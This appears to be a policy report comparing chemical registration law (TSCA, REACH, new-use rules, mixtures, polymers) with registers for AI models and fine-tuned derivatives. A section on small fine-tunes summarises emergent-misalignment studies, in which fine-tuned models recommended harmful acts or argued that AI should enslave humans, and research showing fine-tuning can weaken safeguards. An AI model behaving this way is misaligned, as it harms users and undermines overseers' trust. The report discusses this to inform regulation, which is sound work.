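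Registering everything at once would have been impossible, so old substances got a transition. Companies that pre-registered them by December 2008 could keep selling and had until one of three dates to submit the full file:

- 30 November 2010 for substances at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, and for some especially hazardous ones at lower volumes;
- 31 May 2013 for those at 100 tonnes or more;
- 31 May 2018 for those at one tonne or more.

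New substances had no such grace period, and those already on ELINCS counted as registered. Companies pre-registered about 143,000 substances but had fully registered only about 21,500 by the last deadline. Because pre-registration cost almost nothing, many companies had pre-registered substances they never went on to sell in quantity.

### How REACH decides that two substances are the same

Under REACH, each substance should have one registration. Companies that make the same substance must file together and share the cost of tests, so they first have to agree that their substances are the same. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance on naming substances provides conventions for deciding this, based on composition.

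If one constituent makes up at least 80% of a substance's weight, the substance takes that constituent's name and the rest usually counts as impurities. One company's solvent at 92% purity and another's at 97% are therefore normally the same substance. If several constituents each make up between 10% and 80%, the name includes all of them. Some products, such as petroleum fractions and plant extracts, vary too much for either approach, so companies identify them mainly by source material and production process.

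During the transition, companies settled the question among themselves in forums set up for each substance. Today, a company that wants to register a substance sends the agency an inquiry with its composition and laboratory data. The agency then tells the company whether anyone has registered the same substance and puts the companies in touch.

The 80% threshold is a convention, and it doesn't guarantee that two products with the same name are equally safe. A toxic impurity at 1% can change a product's hazards without changing its name, so companies sharing a registration may still have to classify their versions differently.

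A fine-tuned model resembles the petroleum fraction more than the solvent, because the most useful short description of it is usually its starting material and what was done to it. But officials can check a solvent's purity in a laboratory, and there is no agreed equivalent of the 80% threshold for a model's weights.

### What the split did to the market

In 1990 an American company that needed an ingredient could pick any unrestricted substance on the Inventory and start using it immediately. If the company designed a new substance, perhaps a safer one, it had to file a notice, wait, and risk an order restricting its use. The law therefore favoured old chemicals over new ones regardless of their hazards.

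A company under pressure to drop a listed substance could also switch to a chemically similar one on the list. For example, when the EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts from January 2020, paper makers turned mainly to bisphenol S, which was also on EINECS.

The replacement could also be a new substance, as in the best-known PFAS case. The American company DuPont had used PFOA, a PFAS with a chain of eight carbon atoms, to make non-stick coatings since the early 1950s. PFOA was therefore an existing substance under TSCA and never went through premanufacture review. In 2006 the EPA persuaded DuPont and seven other companies to join a voluntary programme to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals by 95% by 2010 and to work towards eliminating them by 2015.

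DuPont's replacement was a process it called GenX, based on a PFAS with a shorter chain interrupted by an oxygen atom. The company notified the EPA in 2008. In January 2009 the agency allowed production under an order that required DuPont to capture or destroy 99% of what would otherwise escape into air and water. In Europe, companies registered the main GenX chemical under REACH at between 10 and 100 tonnes a year. By July 2019 the EU had added the chemical to its list of substances of very high concern, citing its persistence, mobility in water and probable effects on health.

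GenX went through a review that PFOA had never faced, so this wasn't simple evasion. The review led to an order that set conditions, but it treated GenX as a separate substance with little data of its own, so decades of experience with PFOA could inform the decision but not settle it. The order also had a gap. In 2017, residents of North Carolina learned that GenX was in the Cape Fear River, which supplied their drinking water. Chemours, which had taken over the plant from DuPont, told state officials that the GenX came mainly from another production line, where it formed as a by-product. The order didn't cover that line, so the chemical was controlled in one part of the plant but had been flowing into the river from another.

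### How a significant new use rule works

An order on a new substance binds only the company that filed the notice, as EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains. Once the substance joins the Inventory, a competitor can make it without following the order. The first company would then be paying for filters and respirators that its competitor could leave out.

The EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule, usually in these steps:

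1. The EPA reviews a premanufacture notice and issues an order, for example allowing two uses and requiring respirators for workers.
2. It then publishes a rule that defines any other use, or work without respirators, as a "significant new use" of the substance.
3. A later maker or processor that keeps to the conditions can go ahead without filing anything.
4. One that wants to depart from them must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. It must then wait for the same kind of decision as the maker of a new substance.

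The rule attaches the conditions to the substance instead of the company. A company can always apply to depart from the conditions, so the rule doesn't ban anything outright. After issuing an order, the EPA must either begin work on such a rule or explain why it won't. The Inventory marks substances under an order with "5E" and those under a final rule with "S", so a company looking one up can see that further conditions exist.

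One example is a September 2010 rule on a type of multi-walled carbon nanotube, a microscopic cylinder of carbon that makes plastics stronger. Studies had raised concern about the effects of these nanotubes on the lungs. After a manufacturer notified the EPA, the agency issued an order in 2008 that required gloves, protective clothing and full-face respirators where workers might be exposed. The order also limited the nanotubes to certain uses, chiefly as an additive in plastics and a support for industrial catalysts. Under the 2010 rule, any departure from those conditions by anyone else counted as a significant new use.

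The EPA needed two attempts to issue the rule. In June 2009 it first used a fast procedure that works only if nobody objects. Somebody did, so the agency had to withdraw the rule and take a full round of comments. In the meantime, a second manufacturer could have started making the same nanotubes without the order's conditions. The EPA usually doesn't count a use as new if it was already under way when the agency proposed the rule, so delay can permanently exempt a use from the rule.

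The nanotube rule was also limited to the substance in that notice. Because the substance's exact identity was confidential, another producer might have to ask the EPA whether its own nanotubes were the same. If they were different and not on the Inventory, the producer had to file a premanufacture notice. The rule stopped applying once the nanotubes were embedded in hardened plastic, so it covered a company making the plastic but not one that bought the finished material to cut into tennis rackets.

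The EPA now issues such rules in batches. *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2018), issued that August, covered 145 substances subject to orders and again used the fast procedure. A final rule in August 2019 also covered 145 substances, which suggests that the earlier batch had met objections too. The agency completed another batch on 29 May 2026 and proposed the next on 10 June, according to IHMM, an American institute that certifies hazardous-materials professionals.

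GAO auditors found in 2005 that the EPA had written such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals. The volumes and uses in a premanufacture notice are estimates, and the Act did not bind a company to them without an order or a rule. A company that told the EPA it planned to make a few tonnes for one factory could later sell thousands of tonnes for household products. *Significant New Use Rules for New Chemicals Completing PMN Review*, a chapter in a legal handbook, later reported more than 900 rules, one of which covered over 250 PFAS.

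### Where reform stands in late 2026

Neither system is about to change much. In the United States, both houses of Congress held hearings early in 2026 on draft amendments to TSCA, and the Senate's version focused on new chemicals. More than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Congress then postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. A stopgap law signed on 2 September extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

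After the elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not change the substance of the Act.

In 2020, the European Commission promised to revise REACH. The revision was to include changes to the registration system, according to European Outdoor Group's *REACH revision not to be continued*. The Commission's review board rejected a first draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. She argued that companies needed legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). In September, Lorusso (2026) noted in *Is the Mixture Assessment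 Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that the Commission could still amend the technical annexes, but that larger reforms, such as registering polymers, no longer appeared to be under consideration.

### Models already in circulation

Suppose Heron, the base model from the earlier examples, had been on sale for a year when a register opened. Under a register modeled on the American law of 1976, officials would add Heron's name to a list and leave its users alone. Under one modeled on REACH, Heron's developer would get a deadline for filing the same information as the developer of a new model. McKernon and colleagues chose thresholds that would keep older models off the list altogether, which is a looser approach than either law takes.

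Exempting old base models is less risky than exempting old chemicals was. A solvent from the 1970s still works, and a company may have no reason to replace it. Base models go out of date within a few years, so an exemption for old ones should matter less as time passes. The danger is in what people build on them, because an open model's weights remain usable and anyone can fine-tune them or combine them with newer ones. If derivatives inherited the exemption, developers would have a reason to keep starting from exempt models.

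If every model released before 1 January were exempt, a developer with a model nearly ready would also try to publish it in December. REACH's staged deadlines avoid this because being early only postpones registration. A register of models could likewise start with the most widely used ones, measured by downloads or business customers, and add the others over several years. If the developer of an open-weight model had closed, somebody else would have to register it. REACH requires each maker or importer to register, so the nearest equivalent would be the companies offering the model commercially, which could share one file.

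China's short-lived 2024 clause had no transition period for start-ups already building on Llama 2. A deadline for filing that model might have preserved the requirement, if someone had been willing to file it.

The two kinds of register also treat unlisted things in opposite ways. Under TSCA, a substance that isn't on the Inventory is new, and its maker normally has to notify the EPA. This applies even if the company made the substance by altering a listed one. Under the 2024 registry design, the start-up's distilled version of Heron could escape registration because it was different from Heron. Copying the American default would close that gap, but it would also bring in an enormous number of hobby projects, so it would need an exemption for small ones.

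A significant new use rule has a clearer counterpart. Officials could accept Heron for general use but require anyone who wants to connect it to laboratory equipment, for instance, to give 90 days' notice. The condition would apply to Heron rather than to its developer, so it would bind even a company that had downloaded the weights and never dealt with the developer. It would cover the medical company's fine-tuned version only if the law counted that version as Heron.

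## When does a modified model need its own registration?

A regulator can treat the medical company's fine-tuned copy of Heron as Heron or as a new model. In the European Union it would almost certainly still count as Heron, because a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Sabio interprets China's rules as requiring a company that fine-tunes a model at all to put its public service through a full filing. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar models under one entry, with a new full filing after an increase of about 20% in size, data or computation.

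The computation used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change it a great deal. Nobody has yet found an inexpensive test that reliably identifies the modifications that matter.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model but has no register of all base models. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials interpret the provider's duties. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but companies have good reason to follow them because only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act.

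The duties depend mainly on training compute, the number of operations that went into training the model.

- Above 10^23 operations, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It doesn't have to tell the Commission that the model exists.
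- Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Only models with systemic risk are therefore subject to anything like registration. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The two weeks can start before training ends, because companies plan large training runs well in advance. The notice must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it must publish a list of the models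 with systemic risk.

Far more models fall into the lower group. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Providers of free, open-source models in this group can skip the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

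Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, much as REACH gave existing chemicals a deadline. The duties applied to newer models immediately, although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

### The one-third rule

If Heron's own developer trains it further, the result is still the same model, however much compute the developer uses. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its first large training run and including everything the developer does to it afterwards. The developer has to keep the model's existing documentation up to date.

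Another company that modifies Heron becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of a significant change. It reasons that a modification this large probably involved a lot of new data, and that Heron's developer could not have foreseen the effects. The guidelines cite no experiments to show why the threshold should be a third instead of a tenth or a half. The Commission accepts that few modifications would currently reach it, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

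A company may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines give it a substitute:

- for a base model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

A company whose modification crosses the threshold has fairly light duties if the base model does not have systemic risk. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need cover only the modification and the new data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the base model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must also notify the Commission and meet the testing and security duties.

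Many companies fine-tune a model through the developer's API and never hold the weights, so it may be unclear whether the company or the developer has modified it. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case judgement and suggest that control of the weights may matter. A hobbyist may fall outside the rules altogether, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they are free.

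The final guidelines also leave a gap just below 10^25 operations. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe an earlier draft under which a company would also have become a provider if its modification took a model's total compute over 10^25 for the first time. They approved of this rule because it would have stopped developers from avoiding the stricter duties by splitting the work between companies, but the final guidelines don't include it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. Neither company then has to notify anyone, unless officials look beyond their own one-third indicator.

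A company can also become responsible for a base model without changing it. If Heron's terms of use clearly exclude the EU, and a German company builds Heron into a product for sale there anyway, the German company counts as Heron's provider. Otherwise nobody in the EU market would be responsible for the model.

The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as technology and the market change, but it doesn't appear to have revised the one-third figure since 2025.

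### A worked example

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose Heron has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is then 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

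Now suppose the medical company fine-tunes all of Heron's weights on 100 million tokens, roughly 150,000 discharge summaries of 500 words each. This takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. Reaching the threshold would take 50,000 times as many operations.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. For anyone who retrains all the weights in this way, the one-third rule therefore depends only on whether they used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. In Heron's case, a third is 5 trillion tokens, far more text than any hospital has.

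| Measure, applied to Heron | Operations | New training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The medical company's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^19 | 100 million |
| EU threshold if Heron's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| 20% rise under the 2024 registry proposal | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3 trillion |
| EU threshold if Heron's compute is known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |

In this example, the substitute threshold is about 60 times lower than the true one. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore makes its customers more likely to count as providers, at least if they can't work out the figure themselves. The medical company would still be far below even the lower threshold.

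At this size, Heron itself would not have to be notified in the EU, since its 6.3 × 10^24 operations are below the threshold of 10^25. It would also fall below all the general size thresholds in the 2024 registry proposal, including 10^26 operations. The earlier examples assumed that Heron was on a register, but a 70-billion-parameter model might not be.

### Grouping models into families

McKernon and colleagues were trying to solve a different problem, which was how to stop a developer's own updates from flooding the register. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. By 2024 there were at least fifty. The FDA handles a similar problem by letting a manufacturer register several strengths of a drug together if they have the same active ingredient, but it requires a separate registration for a version that enters the body differently.

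Under the proposal, a developer would register a family of models and describe its most capable member on each of several measures. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in size, total compute, training data or a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers without help. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

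The proposal also has time limits, because better training methods can make a later model much more capable than an earlier one of the same size. It suggests a complete new entry for versions released more than three years after the first registration, but elsewhere requires a new family after two years. If both applied, the two-year limit would make the three-year limit redundant.

Developers would be tempted to register all their models as one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, every model in a family would have to meet the same security requirements and have the same open or closed status. If one model became capable enough to fall under a stricter rule, that rule would apply to the whole family.

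The 20% test could be easy to get around. If each version becomes the baseline for the next, a developer could increase a model's compute by 19% five times, more than doubling it, without filing a full entry. Measuring each increase from the last full entry would prevent that. The EU rule has a similar weakness when several companies modify a model in turn, each using slightly less than a third of the original compute.

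The family rule gives little guidance on other people's derivatives because it covers versions that a developer adds to its own family, and the medical company has no family. But the proposal counts a model's original training compute along with any later fine-tuning. Read literally, this means that every fine-tuned copy of a model above 10^26 operations is also above 10^26, so anyone who offered one to the public would have to register it. The EU avoids that result by counting only the compute used in the modification. The register was meant to be small, so the result is probably unintended, but the proposal would need an exception to prevent it.

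### Which base models a compute threshold catches

No rule for derivatives can link them to a base model that was never registered. Compute thresholds are becoming a less reliable way to decide which base models should be registered.

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Hacker and Holweg warn that progress in distillation and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, may soon make high thresholds obsolete. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as a sign of this. The 2024 proposal partly guards against the problem with a lower threshold for models with dangerous abilities, but that threshold can apply to a model trained on general data only after someone has tested the model for those abilities.

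Officials checking whether a model crosses a threshold may also have little evidence beyond the developer's own figure. The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

A lower threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI broadly agrees, concluding from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it reduces the paperwork but makes the first problem worse, because models trained more efficiently drop out.

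Compute is still useful because a developer can easily calculate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it as a first filter to find models that warrant notification and closer testing, with other measures added over time. That is reasonable for base models, but modifications are harder to filter because the ones that need attention can be among the smallest.

### Small fine-tunes with large effects

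Hacker and Holweg argue that fine-tuning should not be treated as insignificant just because the dataset is small. They point to "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending harmful acts or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions.

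In a comparison run, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. After this training the model showed almost none of the bad behaviour. Only one of the two fine-tunes changed the model's behaviour broadly, but a compute threshold would be unlikely to distinguish them, because they used about the same amount of compute and nearly the same data.

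At a few hundred tokens each, 6,000 examples come to about two million tokens. Fine-tuning Heron on them would take roughly 8 × 10^17 operations. The EU threshold is about 2.5 million times higher.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained adapters on bad advice, including medical advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, much smaller than the models in earlier work.

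Both groups used deliberately bad training data, and the 20% figure applies to selected questions, not ordinary use. Fine-tuning on a hospital's discharge summaries would probably not have the same effect. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers could also make chat models somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. The medical company might therefore weaken Heron's safeguards without knowing.

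These results make compute hard to defend as the only trigger for a new registration. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to cover Betley and colleagues' model would also cover nearly every other fine-tune.

### Measuring the change itself

An alternative is to test the model before and after it is modified. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this.

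One method is to compare broad abilities. Testers score each model in four areas of cognitive ability, then add up the sizes of the differences, whether gains or losses. If Heron scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 and the medical version scored 4, 5, 3 and 2, the distance between them would be 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The law would treat the medical version as a new model if the distance exceeded some limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this method because general-purpose models are defined by their range of abilities, and because regulators could use the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

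The other is to compare answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same overall score but get different questions wrong. Two good models will also agree on many questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose Heron and the medical version each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on about 65%. If they agree on 90%, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means they always agree with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

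Neither method would necessarily have caught the model trained on insecure code. The training mainly changed how the model tended to answer, which a test of ability can miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a profile of a model's tendencies, but leave it for future work. Comparing individual answers could detect such a change, but the tester would need to know which subjects to ask about.

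Counting losses as well as gains also has odd results. Making a model worse is much easier than making it better, so a badly quantised copy that had lost half its abilities could count as new while a slightly more dangerous version did not. A regulator could count only gains, but would then miss a model that had lost the ability to refuse harmful requests.

The study describes testing as "moderately burdensome" and sets no limit for either measure, on the grounds that this is a policy choice. It proposes experiments to find less burdensome substitutes for testing. For example, researchers could quantise several models to different levels of precision, measure how much each one's abilities changed, and see whether the level of precision predicts the change. They could do the same for the most popular kinds of fine-tuning. If the predictions were accurate enough, a small company could look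 up its method in a table instead of testing its model. The comparison in the insecure code study suggests that a table based only on the amount of data would be unreliable.

### Changes of use and safeguards

A rule could also depend on what people do with the model. The AI Act already does this for finished systems. If a company takes an AI system that isn't high-risk and uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as credit scoring or recruitment, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT. The bank from the earlier examples would trigger such a rule if it used Heron to decide who gets a loan, but not if it used Heron to answer customers' questions.

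A registration rule based on a list of uses covers products that don't change the model's weights, which compute thresholds can't do. It is also easy for a company with one clear purpose to follow, because the company only has to check the list. American significant new use rules for chemicals work in a similar way.

It suits base models less well. Heron has no single intended purpose, so there may be nothing for a new use to depart from. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, warns that the purpose and risk category of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern. The hobbyist who uploads a merged model might state no purpose, leaving the duty to register with whoever uses it next. A regulator would then have to watch many users instead of a smaller number of people who modify models.

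Another possible trigger is a change to the model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that a downstream developer can increase risk by improving a model's capabilities or by compromising its safety features. Registration rules could require a developer to file a new entry if it deliberately disabled protections described in the base model's entry, or if the modified model did noticeably worse on the same safety tests.

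A rule about deliberate changes would cost honest developers almost nothing, but people with bad intentions would ignore it and the medical company wouldn't realise the rule applied to it. Requiring everyone to repeat the safety tests would catch more accidents. The cost would depend on whether Heron's developer published the tests in a form that others could run, which it might refuse to do for tests about weapons. Passing would show only that the model was safe in the ways the tests covered.

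Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third compute threshold but also requiring "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong, based on methods engineers use to rate how likely, serious and detectable a failure is. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the scan, but a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on hate speech would become a provider even if it used very little compute.

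A scan is the most practical of the alternatives for a small company, since it takes much less work than a full evaluation. But the company would be assessing itself, with a strong incentive to find no major risks. A scan could also miss the kind of surprise that worries Hacker and Holweg. Someone scanning Betley and colleagues' data would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but probably not that it would argue for enslaving humans.

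### The case for sparing small developers

The best argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would cover more derivatives than a regulator could handle. If only one in a hundred of the 1.86 million models counted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* needed its own registration, the register would have more than 18,000 entries. By comparison, the EPA struggles to review a few hundred new chemicals on time.

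Officials would learn very little from most of those files. The typical fine-tune makes a model better at a particular job or changes its tone, and the developer may be one person with no lawyer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A strict rule might also lead small companies to buy finished products from the largest developers instead of fine-tuning, or to fine-tune without telling anyone.

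It may also take less work to deal with a risk at its source. If Heron has a weakness that fine-tuning tends to expose, its developer can fix it once, whereas thousands of downstream companies would each have to find it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* expects rules requiring base model developers to limit the risks of modification to be necessary. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its API can refuse dangerous training data or test the results. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so the argument is weaker for open-weight models, which are also the easiest to modify. The paper accepts that direct duties on downstream developers may be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

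The law still applies to a fine-tuner below the threshold. The medical company may have duties because of how hospitals use its product, and Hacker and Holweg argue that it could be liable for harm under ordinary negligence law. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful, but it applies mainly after someone has been hurt and can prove who was responsible, and it doesn't give regulators a record of which models exist.

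Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a modified model needs either a full entry or none. The burden on small developers comes mainly from documentation and testing, which a register could require only for modifications that are large, aimed at a sensitive use or known to weaken safeguards. For other modifications, it could adapt the lightest requirement in McKernon and colleagues' proposal, under which a developer reports only a new version's name. A downstream developer selling a modified model could report its name, its parent and the kind of change made. This would take a few minutes, and many developers already enter similar information on Hugging Face. If Heron turned out to have a serious flaw, officials would have a list of companies to contact, although it would omit any that hadn't named Heron as the parent.

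## How did chemical law treat mixtures, and what are the equivalents for AI models?

Chemical inventories list ingredients, so a company that blends listed substances into a new paint doesn't register the paint. In the European Union, a company that makes a new plastic registers the plastic's building blocks instead of the plastic. A register of base models that left out derivatives would work the same way. This is tolerable in chemistry because regulators can often predict a mixture's hazards from its ingredients, and most plastics are less hazardous than the chemicals that go into them. Neither reason generally holds for AI models. The comparison works well for a product that passes questions to several unmodified models, but badly for distillation.

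### Why inventories leave out mixtures

In chemical law, a mixture is a combination of substances that haven't reacted to form a new one. There are far too many possible mixtures to list. The 42,578 active substances on the TSCA Inventory could form about 906 million pairs and 13 trillion sets of three, not counting different proportions.

The EPA's guidance paper *Inventory Representation for Products Containing Two or More Substances* (2015) sets out the American rule. The Inventory covers each ingredient of a mixture but not the mixture itself. A company can combine listed substances in any way without sending a premanufacture notice, which the EPA says gives processors "considerable flexibility". An ingredient that isn't on the Inventory counts as a new substance, even if it is only ever sold in a mixture. A paint made of linseed oil and titanium dioxide therefore has no entry of its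 own and depends on the entries for its two ingredients.

How a company makes a product often doesn't affect whether the EPA treats it as a mixture. For example, a company can make a pine-oil cleaner by stirring in ready-made soap, or by adding coconut acids and lye so that soap forms in the tank. The second method involves a chemical reaction, but the result is identical, so the EPA treats both as mixtures of the same three substances. When the EPA compiled the first Inventory, it created a few broad categories for the substances in glass, cement and ceramics, because it agreed with industry that they would be very difficult to identify.

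REACH has a similar rule. Under Article 6 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the text of REACH, the duty to register a substance applies whether it comes alone or in a mixture. An importer of paint therefore has to find out what is in the paint. Many importers don't comply. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for ministers, reports that in a recent round of inspections in 29 countries, one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

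A restriction on an ingredient can still apply to the finished product. For example, an older text of the law, on reachonline.eu's *polymers* page, bars the sale of many plastic goods coloured with cadmium if the metal makes up more than 0.01% of the plastic. An inspector can enforce this with a laboratory test, without knowing who made the pigment.

### Safety data sheets

Nobody registers the paint, so companies have to pass information about its hazards from one to the next. The main tool is the safety data sheet, a standard document with 16 sections on topics such as composition, hazards, first aid and protective equipment. REACH requires suppliers to give business customers a sheet for any hazardous substance or mixture. In the United States, the duty comes from workplace safety rules instead of TSCA.

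Suppose a factory buys a solvent and a pigment to make paint. It receives a safety data sheet for each, works out the paint's hazards and writes a third sheet for its customers. It often doesn't have to test the paint, because EU law has rules for calculating a mixture's hazards from its ingredients. For example, a paint containing at least 0.1% of a known human carcinogen normally counts as carcinogenic. If the solvent's maker later discovers a new hazard, it must send a revised sheet to everyone it has supplied in the past 12 months.

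This works without a central list of paints, but it depends on every company in the chain passing on accurate information. The sheet also doesn't have to give the full recipe.

### A code for poison centres

When a child drinks floor cleaner, a safety data sheet is of little use to the parent. The parent or a doctor will call a poison centre, which needs to know exactly what was in the bottle. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/542* (2017), poison centres and similar bodies reported trouble identifying the mixture in up to 40% of calls, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

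The regulation introduced the unique formula identifier, a 16-character code for hazardous mixtures. A company generates the code with a free online tool, files it along with the mixture's composition and hazards, and prints it on the label. A caller can then read the code to a poison centre, which can look up the composition.

Companies often change their recipes slightly, so they are allowed to file a range for each ingredient instead of an exact percentage. The ranges must be narrow for the most dangerous ingredients. If one makes up 10% to 25% of the product, for instance, its range can be at most three percentage points wide. A company needs a new code if it adds, removes or replaces an ingredient or goes outside a declared range, with a few exceptions such as small changes of perfume.

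A company that does not know everything in a mixture it buys as an ingredient can file that mixture's own code, and the poison centre can look up the rest. Ireland's chemicals regulator, HSA, describes how this helps foreign suppliers keep their recipes secret from importers. A supplier can file its recipe through a legal entity in the EU and give the importer only the code.

The EU therefore ended up with files on individual mixtures, but only hazardous ones, and the files are for emergencies rather than for deciding what may be sold. The common requirements applied from January 2021, according to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). That was more than 13 years after REACH took effect.

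Compliance is patchy. ECHA's *Enforcement of the notifications to the Poison Centres* (2026) reports on checks of 1,597 mixtures in 18 countries in the first half of 2025. Companies had failed to file 19% of the required notifications, and 15% of the labels that needed a code lacked one. For 17% of mixtures, the filed information did not match the safety data sheet, especially on ingredients and toxicity. The sample was not designed to represent the whole market. The figure for labels may be too low because, for most of the project, inspectors understood that shops could still sell some older stock without a code, which officials later decided was not allowed.

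### Why the EU registers monomers but not polymers

A polymer is a large molecule made by linking many small ones, called monomers. Polyethylene, for example, is a polymer of ethylene. Polymers aren't mixtures, because the monomers have reacted with each other, but REACH still exempts them from registration and requires companies to register the monomers instead.

A company that makes or imports a polymer has to register a monomer only if nobody further up the supply chain has done so and both of these conditions hold:

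- the monomer makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight;
- the total amount of the monomer in the polymer is at least one tonne a year.

Suppose a company imports 100 tonnes a year of a plastic that is 90% styrene, 9% a second monomer and 1% a third. Nobody has registered the monomers upstream, so the company must register styrene (90 tonnes) and the second monomer (9 tonnes). The third monomer meets the one-tonne threshold but not the 2% threshold, so the company does not have to register it. A German factory that made the same plastic from registered monomers would not have to register anything.

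Four chemical companies challenged this rule in *Case C‑558/07, S.P.C.M. and others* (2009). They argued that monomers lose their individual character once bound into a polymer, so it made no sense to register them while exempting the polymer. They also complained that the information was hard to get from suppliers outside the EU, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *European Court Rules Monomers To Be Covered By REACh*. The European Court of Justice rejected the challenge. According to a summary from InforMEA, an environmental law database, the court applied the duty specifically to monomers that have already reacted and found it an appropriate way to achieve the aims of REACH.

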